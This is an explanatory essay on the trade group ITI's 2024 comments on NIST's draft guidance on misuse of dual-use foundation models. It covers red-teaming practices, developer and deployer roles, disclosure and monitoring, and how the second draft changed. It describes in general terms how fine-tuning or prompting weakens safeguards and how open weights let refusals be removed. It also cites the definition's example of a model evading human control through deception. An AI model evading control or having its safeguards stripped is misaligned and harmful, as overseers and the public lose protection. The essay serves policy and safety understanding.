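# ITI's comments on NIST's draft guidance on misuse of foundation models (AI 800-1)

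## The draft guidance and ITI's filing

In 2024 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of technology companies, filed comments on draft US government guidance about keeping people from using powerful AI models to do harm. The guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), is usually called AI 800-1, after its document number. It came from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then a new office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical guidance and has no general power to regulate AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *ITI Offers Recommendations to Improve NIST Guidance on Dual-Use Foundation Model Risks*, a brief trade-press item, ITI asked for three additions: more technical guidance on red-teaming (testing a model or system by trying to make it fail or do harm), an explanation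 of the roles of the organisations involved between a model's development and its final use, and a clear list of what companies should disclose and to whom.

### From the executive order to the draft

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. In Section 4.1(a)(ii), he directed the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines enabling AI developers, especially developers of dual-use foundation models, to carry out red-teaming tests. A subparagraph added guidelines on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of those models, and NIST wrote AI 800-1 in response. Red-teaming was thus the provision's main subject, and risk management was one of the efforts under it. ITI's comments asked for more on red-teaming, which the order had already called for.

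The institute (AISI) is separate from the British body with the same initials. In slides from June 2024, NIST (2024) divided AISI's work into testing, guidance and research. AISI planned to test the most advanced models itself, starting with capabilities that could threaten national security, and to share its findings with the developers. It would also write guidance on testing and safety measures, and do basic technical research on topics such as how models work internally. A consortium of more than 280 organisations from universities, civil society and industry supported AISI. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

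The term "dual-use foundation model" comes from the executive order, which defines it as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns from raw data without human labels. The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with such capabilities still meets the definition if it has safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests.

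This is much narrower than the everyday sense of "dual-use". NIST's July 2024 press announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, explained the term as referring to potential for both benefit and harm, which would cover almost any useful software.

### Seven objectives and what lies under them

The draft runs to 27 pages, with seven objectives and 21 practices, by the count in MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The objectives follow the life of a model from planning to release and after:

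1. Anticipate potential misuse risk: before building a model, the developer works out who might misuse it, for what, and how much damage could follow.
2. Establish plans for managing misuse risk: the developer decides how much risk is unacceptable and plans its security, safeguards and schedule accordingly.
3. Manage the risks of model theft: the developer protects the code and the weights (the trained parameters), and does not build a model that depends on secrecy until that protection is good enough.
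4. Measure misuse risk: the developer tests what the model can do and whether attackers could get past its safeguards.
5. Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models: the developer widens access only when the risk lies within its own limit.
6. Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment: the developer monitors use, prepares for incidents, and protects employees and outside researchers who report problems.
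7. Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk: the developer publishes regular reports, opens its practices to independent scrutiny, and reports incidents to shared databases.

Each objective is an aspiration, and the draft suggests practices for achieving it. Each practice has recommendations for doing it well and a list of documentation that could show others whether the developer did it. A developer may use a different practice if it documents the alternative to a similar standard and explains why it works at least as well.

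Objective 4 shows how the layers fit together and is the part of the draft closest to ITI's request on red-teaming. The first of its two practices, Practice 4.1, is to measure the capabilities that matter for misuse. Some of these are expensive or dangerous to measure directly, so the U.S. AI Safety Institute allowed substitutes. A developer can begin with cheap automated tests on tasks easier than the dangerous one, on the reasoning that a model that fails the easier task probably lacks the harder capability. It can also compare the new model with an older one whose risks it already knows, or use a harmless task that closely resembles the harmful one. If the cheap test is inconclusive or points to danger, the developer moves on to the costly, precise one. It should also test the model together with other tools, as an attacker holding the weights would use it, and allow for the chance that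 an attacker will try harder than the testers did. The matching documentation includes the list of test tasks, a description of each method detailed enough for others to repeat it, and an analysis of how the tasks relate to the capability of concern.

Practice 4.2 covers red-teaming. A developer that wants to conclude that attackers are unlikely to succeed should first verify that an adequately resourced red team could not succeed either. The team should consist of outside experts with no stake in a reassuring result, working towards a goal the developer has specified in advance. The developer then compares the team's expertise, time and resources with those of a realistic attacker. If the team has less of any of these, the developer takes the gap into account when interpreting the result, or compensates by giving the team extra access or an easier task. The developer should consider every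 level of access an attacker might have, from a restricted online interface to possession of the weights, and find the lowest level at which the team succeeds. It should also state how long it expects the result to hold, because ways around safeguards become public over time. Afterwards it can document the team's goal, composition and resources, the results at each level of access, and the strategies the team tried.

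These conditions are strict about who does the testing and how realistic it is, but they give little detail on procedure. The institute did not say how much expert time makes a team "adequately resourced", or what result should count as a pass. It also acknowledged, in a list of open challenges, that methods for evaluating safeguards were at an early stage. A developer could follow all nine recommendations under Practice 4.2 and still have to invent its own test protocol. The additional technical guidance ITI requested could address this gap, although the press account does not specify which technical points ITI meant.

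### Audience, scope and timetable

AISI wrote the draft mainly for a model's initial developers, which it considers to have the most influence over the model's capabilities, its safeguards and how it reaches users. If a developer shares that influence with a partner, such as a cloud company that leads the model's deployment, the partner shares the responsibility. AISI says that companies further downstream that build products on the model or deploy them have "important roles", as do outside evaluators, auditors, civil society groups and government agencies, but the draft does not focus on them. ITI's second request questioned this focus on initial developers.

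The draft covers only deliberate misuse, so it leaves out accidents, bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's confident false statements). For some of these, the institute referred readers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, and to its companion on generative AI. The companion, which NIST finalised on the day it released the draft, lists 12 risks and just over 200 possible actions. The draft also leaves out smaller specialised models. This boundary is awkward because the institute named sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images of real people among the harms, yet conceded in a note that some image generators outside the draft's scope are also open to harmful misuse.

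The guidance is voluntary, though some of its language is severe. Under the draft, a developer should "adjust or halt further development" until it has the risk of theft under control, and an appendix raises the possibility of not developing a model at all if no available safeguard is sufficient. The developer sets the threshold that triggers these steps and may weigh the model's expected benefits in setting it. The draft gives no outside body the power to overrule the developer.

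NIST released the draft on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the executive order. Conrad Stosz, AISI's director of policy, explained it at a webinar held by ITI the following Tuesday, well before comments were due. According to MeriTalk, he said that the practices were not exhaustive, that there was "a lot of room for improvements", and that a final version would follow later in the year.

The formal invitation, NIST's *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document* (2024), appeared in the Federal Register on 8 August, with comments due by 9 September 2024. It contained five optional questions. Three concerned the practical obstacles to meeting the objectives, how risks differ with the type of model and its release, and the place of real-world monitoring. The fourth was how the documentation examples could convey useful information while protecting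 company secrets. The fifth was how the guidance could help organisations across the AI supply chain work together, including by addressing the roles of developers and their partners. ITI's requests on disclosure and on roles correspond closely to the last two questions, so the institute had already invited comment on both points. None of the questions mentioned red-teaming.

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society responded, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. On 15 January 2025, AISI published a second draft rather than the final version that Stosz had expected in 2024. The new draft added appendices on methods of evaluation, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cyber misuse. It gave more weight to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. It also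 included more for developers of open models and for other organisations in the supply chain, though developers remained the main audience. The draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also cites a second mandate, a government memorandum that assigned the institute to issue guidance on testing and managing the risks of such models. NIST's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025) opened another round of comments under docket NIST-2025-0001, due by 15 March 2025.

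### ITI and the record of its filing

In an earlier filing to NIST, dated 2 February 2024, ITI (2024) said its members include hardware, software, digital services, semiconductor, network equipment and internet companies, as well as other businesses that rely on such technology. It said that its members both develop and use AI, and that nearly all of them operate globally. ITI therefore represents both companies that train large models and companies that build other companies' models into their products, two groups with different stakes in who must manage which risk.

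By 2024, ITI had published global AI policy recommendations (in 2021) and contributed to NIST's work on the AI Risk Management Framework. Its AI Futures Initiative, a group of technical and policy experts set up in 2023, had produced papers on foundation models and the "AI value chain" (ITI's term for what NIST calls the supply chain) and on authenticating AI-generated content.

The record of ITI's comments on AI 800-1 is slight. ExecutiveGov's short item is based on an announcement that ITI made on a Thursday, and gives no fuller date. It adds a little detail to the three requests. ITI wanted red-teaming guidance specific to dual-use foundation models, to help organisations that want to make AI systems secure. ITI also wanted the guidance to cover the capabilities, roles and responsibilities of the different organisations in the value chain, and to identify the points at which each could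 take responsibility. Including capabilities suggests that ITI wanted an organisation's duties to depend on what it is able to do.

In a statement included in the item, Courtney Lang, ITI's vice president of policy, called "a consistent understanding of misuse risks and ways to address them" key to AI safety. Lang said that if NIST took up the industry's feedback, it could strengthen the document and give those involved a playbook, with more consistency and accountability and less risk for consumers and businesses. The statement is worded like a press release and commits ITI to little, but it places the association among those who wanted the guidance to exist and to be more specific, at least on these three subjects.

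A search found neither ITI's news release nor the text of the filing, and no ITI comment on the second draft. The exact wording of the requests, the arguments behind them and any further points ITI made are therefore unknown. ITI may well have made further points, since the February filing runs to twelve pages and covers international standards, risk thresholds and many other subjects, and an association that publicises a filing usually mentions only a few of its points.

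That February filing is the best available guide to ITI's reasoning. ITI submitted it in response to a NIST request for information about the agency's tasks under the same executive order, with Lang listed as the contact. It covers red-teaming, value-chain roles and disclosure at some length, which can explain why ITI would make the three requests. But ITI wrote it almost six months before AI 800-1 appeared, and mostly about generative AI in general, with little on deliberate misuse, so it doesn't show what ITI thought of particular passages in the draft.

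## Who should be responsible, and what should be disclosed

ITI's requests on roles in the value chain and on disclosure are closely linked in its February 2024 filing. ITI argued there that whoever has the information about a risk is best placed to manage it, and that different companies have different information.

### Developers, deployers and integrators

ITI defined a developer by what it controls, such as the choice of training data and the testing of the model. In ITI's view, developers are therefore best placed to manage risks in the model itself and to understand what the model can and cannot do. A deployer decides how and for what purpose people will use the model, and often deals with users directly. It can therefore better judge the risks of a particular use, but only if the developer has given it certain information. Without that condition, a developer could hand over a model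 with no explanation and leave the deployer responsible for whatever followed.

ITI wrote much less about integrators, the companies that build a model into a product for others. It said they also have a role but gave them no particular duties. This is a serious omission where misuse is concerned, because an integrator may retrain the model or connect it to other software without the developer or the deployer knowing the details. ITI may have had this gap in mind when it later asked NIST to identify where each organisation could take responsibility, though ExecutiveGov gives no detail on this.

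### What to pass on and what to hold back

ITI listed information that a deployer might find especially useful:

- what data the developer used for training, and how it dealt with bias in that data
- how it assessed and reduced risks to data integrity, sensitive data and access controls
- the system's limitations and intended uses
- how it evaluated the system's capabilities, including the metrics.

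ITI thought end users needed less information. It supported telling them that they are dealing with generative AI when the output could mislead them, as a photorealistic image could, and giving them basic facts such as the system's main limitations. Several ITI members already used model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose, limits and expected accuracy, but ITI did not think a card was necessary or prudent in every case.

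It also warned that disclosure carries risks. An attacker who learns about a system's algorithms or data sources can look for weaknesses to exploit. Details of a dataset can reveal personal information or business secrets. These warnings would explain why ITI later asked NIST to specify who should receive the information as well as what should be disclosed. A test result that is useful to a deployer under contract may also help an attacker if it is published.

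Other trade associations raised the same worry in their comments. BSA (2024), which represents software companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, objected that AISI encouraged developers to publish test results and data sources without protection for trade secrets. It also complained that AISI suggested sharing documentation with the public or selected parties without specifying which documents suited which audience. This is close to ITI's reported request. SIIA (2024), an association of nearly 400 software and information companies, feared that public accounts of misuse risks could give attackers a roadmap, and that concern about legal liability would make companies hesitate to release models.

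The first draft already had some protection against disclosures becoming a roadmap for misuse. It recommended that developers share details of their evaluations only if this would not endanger the public, and details of their safeguards only if the safeguards would remain effective. SIIA called this wording too broad. It does leave the judgement to the developer, but this also means a cautious company could withhold a great deal and still follow the recommendation. BSA's point about trade secrets is stronger, because the draft's limits on publication covered safety but not commercial confidentiality.

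ITI's disclosure list has no entry for dangerous capabilities or for how easily a model's safeguards fail, probably because ITI was writing about generative AI in general. BSA's comments came with a template for the information that companies should pass down the chain. The developer's part includes intended use, known limitations, an overview of the training data and an acceptable use policy, but has no separate entry for misuse tests or safeguards.

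CDT and Data & Society (2024), a civil liberties group and a research institute, wanted AISI to advise developers on telling deployers how uncertain their risk assessments are and how fragile their safeguards may be. One reason is that a measurement made on a model may have little relevance to a product that uses it. For example, a model's tendency to agree with users could be a reasonable measure of its power to manipulate them, but that measure means little in an application that only sets reminders. The other reason is that deployers could make misuse easier by accident if they don't know how fragile the safeguards are. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model with new data, can undo safeguards even when the new data is harmless, and some common prompting methods can weaken them without changing the model.

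The two groups also wanted developers to give deployers testing and mitigation tools, or tell them where to find such tools. They considered this especially important for open-weight models, where the developer may be unable to test a particular use but the deployer can. Meta and Google had already published such tools for their open models.

### An illustrative case

In an invented case, a developer licenses a language model to an integrator, which uses it through the developer's API, an online interface for software. The integrator fine-tunes the model on laboratory protocols, connects it to a search tool for scientific papers and supplies the resulting laboratory assistant to a deployer, which sells access to research laboratories. One customer, registered as a food-testing company, begins to ask questions that together point towards producing a dangerous pathogen.

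Before release, only the developer could have acted. It could have filtered the training data, tested the model's biological capabilities, trained it to refuse dangerous requests and decided who would get access. The integrator knew what it had added and could then have tested the finished assistant again, in case fine-tuning had weakened the refusals. It could also have filtered questions and answers. But the integrator may have seen no reason to retest if the developer never explained that fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

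Once the assistant is on sale, the deployer is best placed to detect misuse. It knows who the customer claims to be, can notice that the questions don't fit a food-testing business, and can suspend the account. The developer may receive the same questions, but through the integrator's account, without names and mixed with every other laboratory's questions. An automatic filter might catch a plainly dangerous request, but a series of ordinary-looking questions would be much harder to distinguish from legitimate research. The developer could cut off the integrator, but that would also cut off the honest laboratories.

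After suspending the account, the deployer needs to report up the chain so that the integrator can improve its filter and the developer can strengthen the model's safeguards and warn its other licensees. ITI's February list covers only information passed down the chain.

The division works less well if the model itself can give substantial help with a weapon. A careful deployer protects only its own product, because a customer it suspends can go to another company that uses the same model with fewer checks. Deployers cannot remove the capability from the model they share, but the developer can try to, or can decide not to release the model.

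Openly released weights cause a different failure, because a customer can download the model, fine-tune away its refusals and run it privately. In ITI's terms, the attacker is then the deployer, and there is no account to suspend. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged in the first draft that sharing weights can greatly limit a developer's ability to monitor and respond to misuse. The developer's main opportunity to reduce the risk therefore comes before release. Partnership on AI (2024), reporting on a workshop it held with GitHub, likewise described the question of a provider's later responsibilities as particularly complex for open models, which others can freely modify.

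### How much a developer can see

The comments on the draft disagreed most sharply about monitoring. The first draft's Practice 6.1 was for developers to watch their distribution channels for misuse "where possible", and to request that outside distributors do the same and report back. BSA replied that this would often be impossible, and went through four ways of distributing a model:

- Through an API, the developer may see something of the model's operation but not the context of use.
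- Through another company's online software, it typically doesn't know who that company's customers are, and contracts or technical measures may limit its view further.
- On a customer's own premises, it sees nothing after delivery.
- With an open release, it doesn't even know who has integrated or deployed the model.

BSA argued that distributors can't always monitor misuse either, because their contracts and privacy policies often forbid them to look at customers' data. There may also be several companies between the developer and the deployer, so that the two have no direct contact. BSA wanted AISI to recognise that deployers may be better placed to monitor misuse. It made a similar argument about reporting incidents, but conceded that even deployers could have difficulty detecting them.

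Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI research, also thought that developers were not best placed to reduce every type of risk, and encouraged AISI to write similar guidance for other actors. But it wanted developers to do more monitoring. It argued that developers that watch their distribution channels are best placed to understand how people use their models, and could publish aggregate figures, as social media platforms do for harmful content.

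The positions of Stanford and BSA partly overlap. Stanford's main example was API access, where BSA accepted that developers have some visibility. Stanford also recognised that API monitoring suits some release strategies better than others. A recommendation that varied with the method of release could give both much of what they wanted.

SIIA went further than either, recommending that NIST reframe the document to cover the whole value chain and "avoid unrealistic expectations of developers". It argued that a developer cannot measure the risk of misuse alone, because that risk depends heavily on who uses a model and how. Like SIIA, ITI wanted AI 800-1 itself to address other actors. The press account does not indicate whether ITI also wanted to lighten developers' duties. The two are separate, since AISI could add guidance for deployers without removing any of the guidance for developers,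 as Stanford proposed.

### The case for keeping the main duty on developers

In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) gave more reasons for focusing on developers. Developers know the most about a model's design and basic capabilities, and precautions they take early can reduce risk across many later applications. AISI also noted that information about chemical and biological threats may be closely guarded, and that even developers may lack the specialists to assess these threats. A small company selling an AI laboratory assistant is unlikely to have more expertise than the developers.

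BSA's point that developers have poor visibility into their models after delivery is a good argument against making them responsible for monitoring every use. It also supports strict duties before release, because a developer that will lose sight of its model has more reason to test the model and its safeguards thoroughly beforehand.

The difficulty with such duties is their effect on open models. Under the first draft, a developer had to manage misuse risk adequately before widening access. SIIA thought this condition would be extremely hard for any developer to meet and perhaps impossible for a developer of open models. It predicted that others would expect developers to reduce the possibility of harm to zero, even though each developer would set its own tolerance for risk. SIIA also pointed to the benefits of open models for research, competition and public safety. These benefits are a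 reason to weigh the risks of an open release carefully, but no one downstream can recall the weights.

### What changed in the second draft

Most of the new material on other organisations is in a section of about two pages. It suggests steps for eight groups, from cloud companies and model hosting platforms to government agencies and the public. Hosting platforms, for instance, can adopt terms of service that reduce misuse, and can set up systems to monitor and report it. Companies that adapt a model, build applications on it or deploy it can use the developer's information as a starting point for managing the risks of their own deployment.

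This answers part of ITI's request. But the U.S. AI Safety Institute grouped adapters, application developers and deployers together, so readers still cannot tell which of them should retest a fine-tuned model or watch for suspicious customers. In the laboratory case, the integrator and the deployer would receive the same advice.

AISI also revised the monitoring practice to recommend that developers plan for differences between deployment strategies and work with downstream companies, cloud providers and law enforcement to track misuse. Despite BSA's objections, AISI kept the recommendation that developers ask distribution channels to monitor for misuse.

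The changes to Objective 7, on transparency, were smaller in wording but important for the question of who receives what.

| Practice | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1, public reports | Results of tests before deployment; details of safeguards, relevant data and internal governance; steps for downstream companies | Also results of tests after deployment; information about data "when possible"; possible alignment with existing public safety commitments |
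| 7.2, sharing risk management practices | Recipients independent of development and deployment, with the power to hold the developer to account | Other developers, deployers and other supply-chain organisations, "as appropriate" |
| 7.3, incident reports | Incidents and hazards, to recipients such as incident databases | Incidents of misuse, to recipients such as incident databases and other developers |

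The most consequential change is in Practice 7.2. The first draft gave its purpose as accountability and recommended that independent recipients be free to disclose a developer's failings publicly. The second draft gives the purpose as advancing the science of AI safety and drops that recommendation. Deployers benefit because AISI now names them among the recipients. The change weakens outside scrutiny, although accountability remains one of the objective's general aims.

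AISI also gave developers more room to withhold information. In a footnote to Practice 7.2, it told them to weigh the benefits of transparency against the risks of exposing sensitive data when choosing recipients and the level of detail. Elsewhere it said that documentation could be for internal records or external sharing, and that a developer might share sensitive details only with national security authorities. These changes fit ITI's February warnings about trade-offs, but AISI still did not list who should receive each kind of document.

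Objective 7 still recommends that developers tell downstream companies what steps to take against misuse. It does not recommend that developers explain how fragile the safeguards are, which CDT and Data & Society had requested. CDT (2025), commenting alone this time, nevertheless called the new draft "a marked improvement".

None of these changes can safely be credited to ITI. The Federal Register notice, as reproduced by FR Tracker, attributes changes in the draft to the previous round of public comment as a whole, and NIST (2025) credited "a variety of stakeholders". The AI Alliance says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations, and the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback.

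ITI's comments may have contributed to the new material on the supply chain, but nobody can trace a particular change to them. The only evidence is a press summary of requests that SIIA, BSA and Stanford also made in some form. There is better evidence that Stanford HAI influenced a change elsewhere in the draft. It had complained that AISI's phrase about describing evaluations in enough detail to reproduce them was too vague, and proposed naming data collection, preprocessing, prompts, inference parameters and evaluator models. AISI added those five items to the second draft, in the same order.

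## Testing, flexibility and standards

ITI also asked for more technical guidance on red-teaming, but ExecutiveGov reports almost nothing about what that guidance should contain. ITI's February 2024 filing gives a fuller idea. In it, ITI also warns NIST against tying companies to particular methods, which is in some tension with the request for more technical detail.

### Red-teaming a model and red-teaming a system

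Red-teaming comes from cybersecurity, where employees or hired specialists attack their own organisation's network as a real intruder would. ITI explained that companies borrowed the word for AI and widened it to cover many more kinds of flaw. An AI red team might write malicious prompts, try to extract the training data, or alter the weights so that the model behaves badly. It may also have to work for longer. A traditional team stops once it has extracted the data, but an AI team may need to continue and test whether the same weakness lets it change the model's behaviour.

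ITI asked NIST to distinguish between red-teaming a model and red-teaming a system, because people sometimes use the terms interchangeably. Red-teaming a model involves attacking only the model, while red-teaming a system also tests the data pipeline, user interface, infrastructure and the processes around them. ITI thought the wider test could help in some circumstances, such as particularly high-risk ones, to show whether the whole system is fit for its purpose.

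The distinction matters for misuse because a model that fails a test by itself may pass inside the product. Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry-supported non-profit that works on safety practices for the most advanced models, made the same distinction in its comments on AI 800-1. It noted that companies often put safeguards on top of a model, for example by automatically adding text to users' prompts to strengthen the model's own protections. A developer needs both test results because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the added safeguards, while customers use the whole system.

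In its first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute mentioned model and system safeguards together without explaining how to test each. In the second, it suggested testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside a downstream product. Of the later changes to the red-teaming advice, this one is closest to what ITI said in February.

ITI also wanted the amount of red-teaming, if any, to depend on a system's level of risk. That is sensible for AI products in general, but less so for dual-use foundation models, which are high-risk by definition. The proposal is also somewhat circular, because a developer often learns how risky a model is by testing it. AISI's advice to begin with tests that need few resources partly addresses this problem.

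ITI and the U.S. AI Safety Institute largely agreed on the limits of red-teaming. ITI said it was no "silver bullet" because it can expose flaws but cannot, by itself, assess or reduce the harm a system may do to society once people are using it. The institute's first draft cautioned that tests in isolation are a poor guide to the likelihood or severity of real harm, partly because many attacks also need equipment, materials and a means of distribution.

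ITI and AISI differed more on who should do the testing. ITI said that there was no mature group of AI red-teamers to carry out external tests, and suggested that companies could use employees from outside the development team. In its first draft, AISI told developers to rely on independent external experts. The second draft treats independence as one factor to consider, alongside expertise and diversity of perspectives. This change suits ITI's position but goes against that of Stanford HAI (2024), which had urged AISI to strengthen its guidance on third-party evaluations. A shortage of outside testers is a practical reason to use employees, but it doesn't make their findings any more independent.

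### Could voluntary guidance become compulsory?

In February 2024 ITI warned that red-teaming would become "de facto mandatory" for certain companies. Executive Order 14110 called for red-teaming guidelines and, in Section 4.2, required developers of dual-use foundation models to give their red-teaming results to the Commerce Department. Those developers would therefore have to run the tests, and would have good reason to run them as NIST described. But methods were changing quickly, and ITI expected that some red-teaming might be automated in future, so detailed guidance could commit companies to outdated practices. ITI wanted NIST to model the guidance on its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which describes outcomes and lets companies choose how to reach them.

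The central step of this argument is sound. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the order used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require ongoing reports on tests done under NIST's red-teaming guidance. NIST could not compel anyone, but its guidance would have shaped what companies had to report.

The argument applies less well to AI 800-1 as a whole. Having to report test results did not oblige a company to set a risk threshold or publish a transparency report. It was also unclear whether AI 800-1 was the red-teaming guidance the order required. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business association, complained that the draft gave no specific guidance on conducting red-teaming tests, and asked NIST to clarify how the draft related to that required guidance. AISI also already let developers substitute other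 practices if they could justify them, and a company with a better method should be able to justify using it.

ITI's warning lost its legal basis on 20 January 2025, five days after AISI published the second draft. That day, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, including its reporting directive, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He reported the revocation to Congress in March in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The draft guidance remained in place because AISI had also based it on the National AI Initiative Act and the national security memorandum. NIST updated its web page on the second draft on 4 February and was still inviting comments.

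Voluntary guidance can also become binding through state law. SIIA told AISI that policymakers had begun to write NIST guidance into legislation, citing Colorado's AI law. It wanted AISI to consider, before finishing the document, what would happen if a regulator required companies to follow every practice, including those that nobody yet knew how to carry out well.

Government contracts can also make voluntary guidance mandatory for companies that want the work. In a January 2025 order on cybersecurity, the White House called for security practices that the government would require when it buys software, and told NIST to develop guidance based on its existing framework for secure software development. President Trump amended that order in June 2025, so it is only an illustration, but the method would work equally well for AI.

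Courts could also give the guidance some weight. If someone used a model to cause serious harm, a victim suing the developer for negligence might cite AI 800-1 as evidence of what a careful developer does. SIIA raised concerns about liability but gave no example of a court using NIST's AI guidance in this way.

These routes are slower and less certain than a federal reporting duty, but none depends on Executive Order 14110, so ITI's concern still applied, with less force, after the order ended. AISI added the word "voluntary" to the opening sentence of the second draft, but NIST had already described the first draft as voluntary in its July 2024 announcement. The word also would not stop a legislature or a purchasing department from making the practices compulsory.

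### ITI's case for consensus standards

ITI wanted NIST to do more of its work through consensus standards, which are voluntary technical standards that open bodies develop by agreement. It was thinking mainly of the joint committees of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. One committee was working on AI risk management, bias, transparency and impact assessment, and another on AI security and privacy. ISO and IEC had also recently published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Companies can seek certification under this standard.

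ITI encouraged NIST to help add new terms to the existing ISO/IEC standard on AI terminology. The executive order used "dual-use foundation models", the EU's AI Act used "general purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the G7 used "advanced AI systems". ITI said that people interpreted these terms slightly differently, and that there was no single understanding of "red-teaming" either.

Each additional national framework also gives ITI's global members more to comply with, and someone has to work out how it corresponds to the others. NIST had produced "crosswalks", documents that match its AI RMF to international standards. ITI argued that if NIST contributed its own guidance to the international bodies, it would need fewer crosswalks and make better use of American experts' limited time.

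This is a reasonable case for the long term, but it offered AISI little to adopt in 2024. ITI acknowledged that AI standards were at an early stage and that globally recognised standards did not exist for every category of the AI RMF. Agreement between many countries also takes time, which is a problem if, as ITI said, red-teaming methods change quickly. ITI also has an interest in where standards are written. It wanted technical experts, including those from industry, at the forefront of writing them, whereas its members could only comment on AI 800-1, which a government office had written.

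The Chamber complained more bluntly that the draft did not use "consensus industry standards", naming ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk, and three NIST documents, including the AI RMF. The criticism is partly unfair, because AISI had said that the first draft built on the AI RMF and had organised its objectives to be consistent with it. AISI had also told developers to consider international security standards, without naming any. In the second draft, AISI named NIST's guides to risk assessment, security controls and secure software, but still no ISO/IEC standard in the main text. It also did little to meet ITI's request for common international terms, keeping the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model and marking it as applying only to these guidelines.

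### Asking for detail and flexibility together

ITI wants both more technical guidance and freedom for developers, but more guidance usually means less freedom. The simplest way to provide both would be for NIST to describe several testing methods, explain what each can establish, and let developers choose. ITI's February filing has a small example, a list of ten techniques and measures for testing AI with a few lines on each. Most concern ordinary accuracy, such as whether a model performs well on data it was not trained on, and only a few have much to do with misuse.

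NIST could also standardise the terms and how each test is recorded, while leaving the test itself open to change. As the Frontier Model Forum pointed out, test questions that become public may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Publication may also help attackers get round protections. The Forum suggested that developers release some of their prompts and data for outsiders to check and keep the rest hidden. For the same reasons, printing the actual tests in official guidance would soon make them less useful.

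Both approaches have drawbacks. Lang's playbook was supposed to bring consistency. If two developers choose different methods from a list, nobody will be able to compare their results, even if both follow the guidance. In its known comments, ITI doesn't say how much consistency it would give up for flexibility.

SIIA made a more definite proposal, asking AISI to provide technical guidance for every practice. Where none existed, AISI should label the practice "aspirational" and indicate when guidance might be available. AISI had used that word in the first draft, but only for the seven objectives. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, similarly said that several of the risks in the draft had no broadly established safety protocols, so AISI should recommend research instead of expecting developers to apply such protocols.

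SIIA's labels would have helped a legislator who was considering writing the practices into law. They would also have given companies an excuse to neglect the practices with the weakest science behind them, such as testing safeguards. In the second draft, AISI only added a footnote saying that some objectives, which it did not identify, may be hard to achieve fully with current science, and that the practices may then mainly help companies make progress toward them.

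The Frontier Model Forum was milder than SIIA about the same problem. It praised AISI for admitting how immature the science was and wanted the practices to change as knowledge improved. It also asked for more detail on who counts as an expert, and suggested that developers consult people with laboratory experience, such as microbiologists and virologists, about biological threats. The Forum's members, like ITI's, evidently thought guidance could be both specific now and easy to revise later.

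### The case for stronger safeguards

EPIC (2024), a privacy research and advocacy centre in Washington, had the opposite worry from ITI, that companies would not follow the guidance at all. It called for strong incentives and accountability mechanisms to make developers and deployers comply. This is a serious objection, since a company in a hurry to release a model could raise its own limit for risk. But EPIC's comments did not specify the incentives, and NIST has no power to impose penalties, so the demand would be better addressed to Congress or to the agencies that buy AI.

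EPIC also objected to the draft's narrow scope. It argued that bias and privacy are part of misuse because attackers can exploit both. In one of its examples, someone deliberately introduces bias into a financial services model and destabilises a market. In another, an attacker studies a model's output to work out whether particular data was in its training set. EPIC wanted red teams to test for privacy weaknesses and asked AISI to address privacy under all seven objectives. ITI's list of red-team attacks includes extracting and poisoning training data, so the two organisations agreed on some of what red teams should look for, despite their different views on compulsion. AISI did not add privacy tests to its red-teaming practice.

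The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wanted much firmer rules. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, MIRI asked for concrete "red lines" in AI development, risk thresholds with quantitative measures that third parties would review, and procedures for quickly withdrawing a model found unacceptably dangerous.

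In February, ITI had described guidelines for setting risk thresholds as critical, but AISI's second draft contains less on the subject than the first. The first draft recommended that developers identify a level of risk they consider unacceptable. The second instead recommends that they match safeguards to the capabilities they expect a model to have. This is closer to the view of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, which had advised against deciding on deployment by comparing estimates of risk with risk thresholds and suggested thresholds based on capabilities as an alternative.

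### Evaluation, marginal risk and open models in the second draft

The new appendix on evaluation is a table of about five pages. It classifies tests by their setting, from written questions to laboratory work, and by how the tester grades the result. It also separates tests of what a model can do alone from tests of what a person can do with its help, and covers how closely a task resembles the real misuse. Each entry has a short description and examples. The table has no step-by-step procedures or pass marks, so it could satisfy a request for both detail and flexibility.

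Whether the appendix satisfies ITI's request depends on what ITI meant by red-teaming. AISI wrote the appendix for Practice 4.1, on measuring capabilities. The executive order defined AI red-teaming broadly, as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, and in that sense the appendix is a substantial answer. Practice 4.2 uses the term more narrowly, for attempts to get past safeguards, which the appendix covers much less. AISI did add to Practice 4.2 that developers should choose a measure of the red team's success, but it left the choice to them.

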